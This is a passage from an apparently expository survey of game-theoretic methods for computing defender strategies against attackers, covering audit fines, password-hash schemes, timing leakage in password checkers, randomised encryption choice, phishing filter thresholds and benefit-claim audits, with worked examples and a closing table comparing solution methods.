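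The 2014 version also allows several auditors, each able to check only certain records. With 200 records, 100 auditors and 200 trial fines, the computation took 234 minutes. Replacing the probability that each auditor checks each record with limits on groups of records reduced this to 81 minutes. For example, if only two auditors can check a group of three records, the probabilities that those records are checked can add up to at most 2. There can be exponentially many such limits, but not when each manager checks only their own staff.

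The CASH search has no comparable guarantee, because fixing the budget B changes the attacker's objective, whereas fixing the fine leaves the employee's objective unchanged. Trying more closely spaced budgets therefore may not bring the answer closer to the equilibrium.

Even a fine grid for k may not be enough. In the game with two passwords and two values, a server facing v = 1.5 loses nothing at k = 3/4, but if k is slightly higher or lower, it loses every password whichever q it picks. The hospital, by contrast, can adjust its checks to make up for a small change in the fine.

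### Making the game zero-sum

A password checker can leak information even if nobody steals the password file. Suppose it compares the typed password with the stored one bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who measures the response time learns how many bits matched.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) models this as a game in which the defender randomises the order of the comparisons and the attacker chooses what to type. The attacker's payoff is the probability of then guessing the password in one try. The defender wants to minimise this probability, so the game is zero-sum.

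The main example in *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) has three-bit passwords, some more common than others. An attacker who types 101 against a checker that works from left to right has a 65.77% chance of guessing the password, about one and a half times the chance before the attempt. The checker makes 1.2747 comparisons on average. Always comparing all three bits reduces the attacker's chance to 43.84%, but takes more than twice as long. Across the six orders of checking the bits and the eight possible inputs, the chance ranges from 49.34% to 93.11%. The defender's best mixture uses the six orders equally often.

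The effect is easier to calculate if all eight passwords are equally likely.

| Checker | Attacker's chance of guessing the password | Average comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, stops at first mismatch | 50% | 1.75 |
| Random order, stops at first mismatch | 33.3% | 1.75 |
| Always compares three bits | 25% | 3 |

With a fixed order, the attacker sees one of four outcomes: acceptance, or a mismatch at the first, second or third comparison. Each outcome allows one guess, so the attacker can be right for four of the eight passwords. With a random order, a mismatch at the second or third comparison is consistent with more passwords. Each of these two outcomes then adds only 1/24 to the attacker's chance of being right, instead of 1/8, and that chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

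The defender gains because the attacker does not know which order the checker used. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two programs, one that outputs a secret bit and one that outputs its opposite. An attacker who knows which program ran can work out the bit from the output, but if the defender picks a program at random and hides the choice, the output reveals nothing about the bit.

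They prove that, for any attack, the attacker's success under a hidden mixture is a convex function of the probabilities. The defender therefore has to minimise the largest of several convex functions, one for each possible attack. Their algorithm starts from equal probabilities, repeatedly adjusts them against the slope of the function that is currently largest, and can get within any chosen ε of the optimum. When success means guessing the password in one try, a linear program would also work, and for three bits it needs only 39 variables.

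Choosing every order with equal probability is not always best. For example, if the attacker knows that the first bit is 0, the best mixture never uses the orders 2-1-3 and 3-1-2. Hiding the order helps the defender only as far as it helps hide the password.

The method needs a list of every order, and even a ten-bit password has 3.6 million. Like the fixed-budget linear program for CASH, the game leaves out the attacker's costs. The omission matters less here because the attacker makes a single timed attempt and does not have to decide when to stop.

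### Letting the attacker see the outcome

In *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, an organisation randomises among encryption algorithms, and the attacker sees which one protects the target before choosing how to attack it. Each attack method has a cost and a chance of success, and the attacker can combine several within a budget.

One example has an attacker with a budget of 500 who values a break of the cipher AES-128 at 1,200. The numbers are invented.

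| Method | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force variant | 20% | 100 |
| Linear cryptanalysis | 35% | 200 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 42% | 280 |
| Side-channel attack | 25% | 120 |

The attacker's best reply is to use every method except differential cryptanalysis. This costs 420 and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.75 = 61%, for a profit of 312. Dynamic programming finds this reply by considering the methods one at a time and recording the best set for each possible amount of spending. Its running time is proportional to the number of methods times the budget, so it is slow for very large budgets. In this example, a faster approximate algorithm chose only differential cryptanalysis, which would have led the defender to expect a success rate of 42%.

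The attacker's reply to AES-128 is the same whether the organisation uses that cipher for 10% or 90% of its data. The defender can therefore calculate a fixed value for each algorithm in advance from the attacker's success and the running costs. The value of a mixture is the weighted average of these values. If the limits on average processor time, memory and delay are linear, the defender's problem is a linear program with no best-reply constraint.

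But the defender then gains nothing from uncertainty and should use only the algorithm with the highest value, unless some limit prevents it. Suppose one algorithm has a value of 8 and takes 100 milliseconds, another has a value of 5 and takes 20 milliseconds, and the average time must not exceed 60 milliseconds. The defender then does best by using each algorithm half the time, for an average value of 6.5. In general, some optimal mixture uses at most as many algorithms as there are binding constraints, counting the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1.

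The same change would make the password game easy to solve, but CASH depends on keeping t secret. If the thief could read t, the server could do no better than with an ordinary hash.

### Working out the reply in advance

In *An Initial Study on Personalized Filtering Thresholds*, Zhao, An and Kiekintveld model spear phishing, in which an attacker sends tailored emails to selected people. The attacker wants a credential that only some employees hold. The defender sets an email filter for each employee, and a stricter filter stops more malicious messages but blocks more normal ones. The attacker sees the settings, targets one employee at a time, and stops after obtaining the credential or when further emails are no longer worth sending.

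A linear program can describe the attacker's best plan, with one variable for each possible set of employees the attacker has not yet compromised. Placing this program inside the defender's problem gives a bilevel program. With 70 employees, it has about 10²¹ of these variables, so solving it directly is impractical.

Zhao and colleagues avoid it by deriving a simple rule for the reply. Let f be the probability that the filter lets a malicious email through, s the probability that the employee falls for it, h the probability that the employee holds the credential, c the cost of an email and V the value of the credential. Compromising the employee takes 1/(f·s) emails on average and yields V·h. The attacker therefore targets the employee if

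f > c/(V·s·h),

regardless of the other employees. The chance of losing the credential is 1 minus the product of (1 − h) over all targeted employees.

For each employee, the defender need only consider setting f at this cutoff, which just deters the attacker, or at 1, which blocks as little normal email as possible. In one of the paper's examples, V is 100 and two employees fall for every malicious email they receive. The first costs the attacker 5 to email and holds the credential with probability 0.4, so the cutoff is 0.125. For the second, the cost is 60, the probability is 0.9 and the cutoff is 0.667. If both filters are set above their cutoffs, the attacker obtains the credential 94% of the time. Lowering only the second employee's filter to its cutoff reduces this to 40%.

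The best settings often leave the attacker indifferent. Zhao and colleagues state that the defender's payoff does not depend on how the attacker breaks ties, but their proof assumes that an indifferent attacker stops. A defender can avoid this assumption by setting f slightly below the cutoff, which blocks only a little more normal email.

They say that finding the best combination may, in the worst case, mean trying all of them, though their solver handled 70 employees within 60 seconds. The structure of the problem allows a much faster method, which they do not mention. Each additional exposed employee adds less to the chance of losing the credential than they would if the others were protected. The defender can therefore rank employees by how much the relaxed filter saves, divided by −ln(1 − h), and compare only the options of exposing the top 0, 1, 2 and so on. For 70 employees, there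 are 71 such options.

The simple rule holds only if the attacker needs just one credential and can try each employee repeatedly with the same chance of success. The model also leaves out untargeted malicious email such as spam, as *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) points out. In the password game, each failed guess changes the value of later ones, so the server cannot judge each password separately.

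### Searching a short list of candidates

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a different kind of audit, in which many people may lie about their circumstances to get a benefit. An agency commits to a probability of auditing each of m possible claims, and the penalties for lying are fixed.

The penalty depends only on the false claim, so everyone who lies prefers the same claim or set of tied claims. People lie if they gain more from it than from their honest claim. The outcome therefore depends mainly on who is honest and which false claim the others make. The algorithm tests two audit policies for each combination of the two and keeps the best policy overall. It takes O(m²) time and can come as close to the optimum as the agency wants.

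Das and colleagues assume that people break ties against the agency, so an exact optimum may not exist. In one of their examples, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and a false claim for 2 brings a penalty of 4 if audited. If the agency audits claims for 2 with probability p, an applicant entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4p by lying, so applicants are honest when p is above 1/4. As p falls towards 1/4, the agency's payoff per applicant rises towards 1.875 but never reaches it. At exactly 1/4 the payoff drops to 0.25, because applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent and are therefore assumed to lie.

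If k is fixed, the password server also has a finite list of candidates, but for a large password file and m = 50 the list is far too long to search.

### Choosing a method

| Method | When to use it | Guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one variable (Blocki and colleagues) | The problem is linear once that variable is fixed, and the attacker has few replies | Proved limit on the error | Many linear programs, or a more complex exact analysis |
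| Make the game zero-sum (Alvim and colleagues) | The attacker's costs do not affect the choice of attack | Within any chosen ε of the optimum | Can mislead if the attacker does weigh costs |
| Let the attacker see the outcome (*A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*) | The attacker really does see it | Exact, if the replies are exact | Randomising hides nothing |
| Work out the reply in advance (Zhao and colleagues) | A simple rule describes the reply | Exact | Few games have such a rule |
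| Search a list of candidates (Das and colleagues) | A short list contains a policy close to the best | As close to the optimum as desired | Needs a new proof for each kind of game |
| Fix the budget, then check the result (Blocki and Datta) | The attacker has too many replies to list | None for the original game | May miss the best commitment |
| Black-box search (Bai and Blocki) | The best reply is quick to compute and there are few variables | None | Cannot show how far the result is from the optimum |
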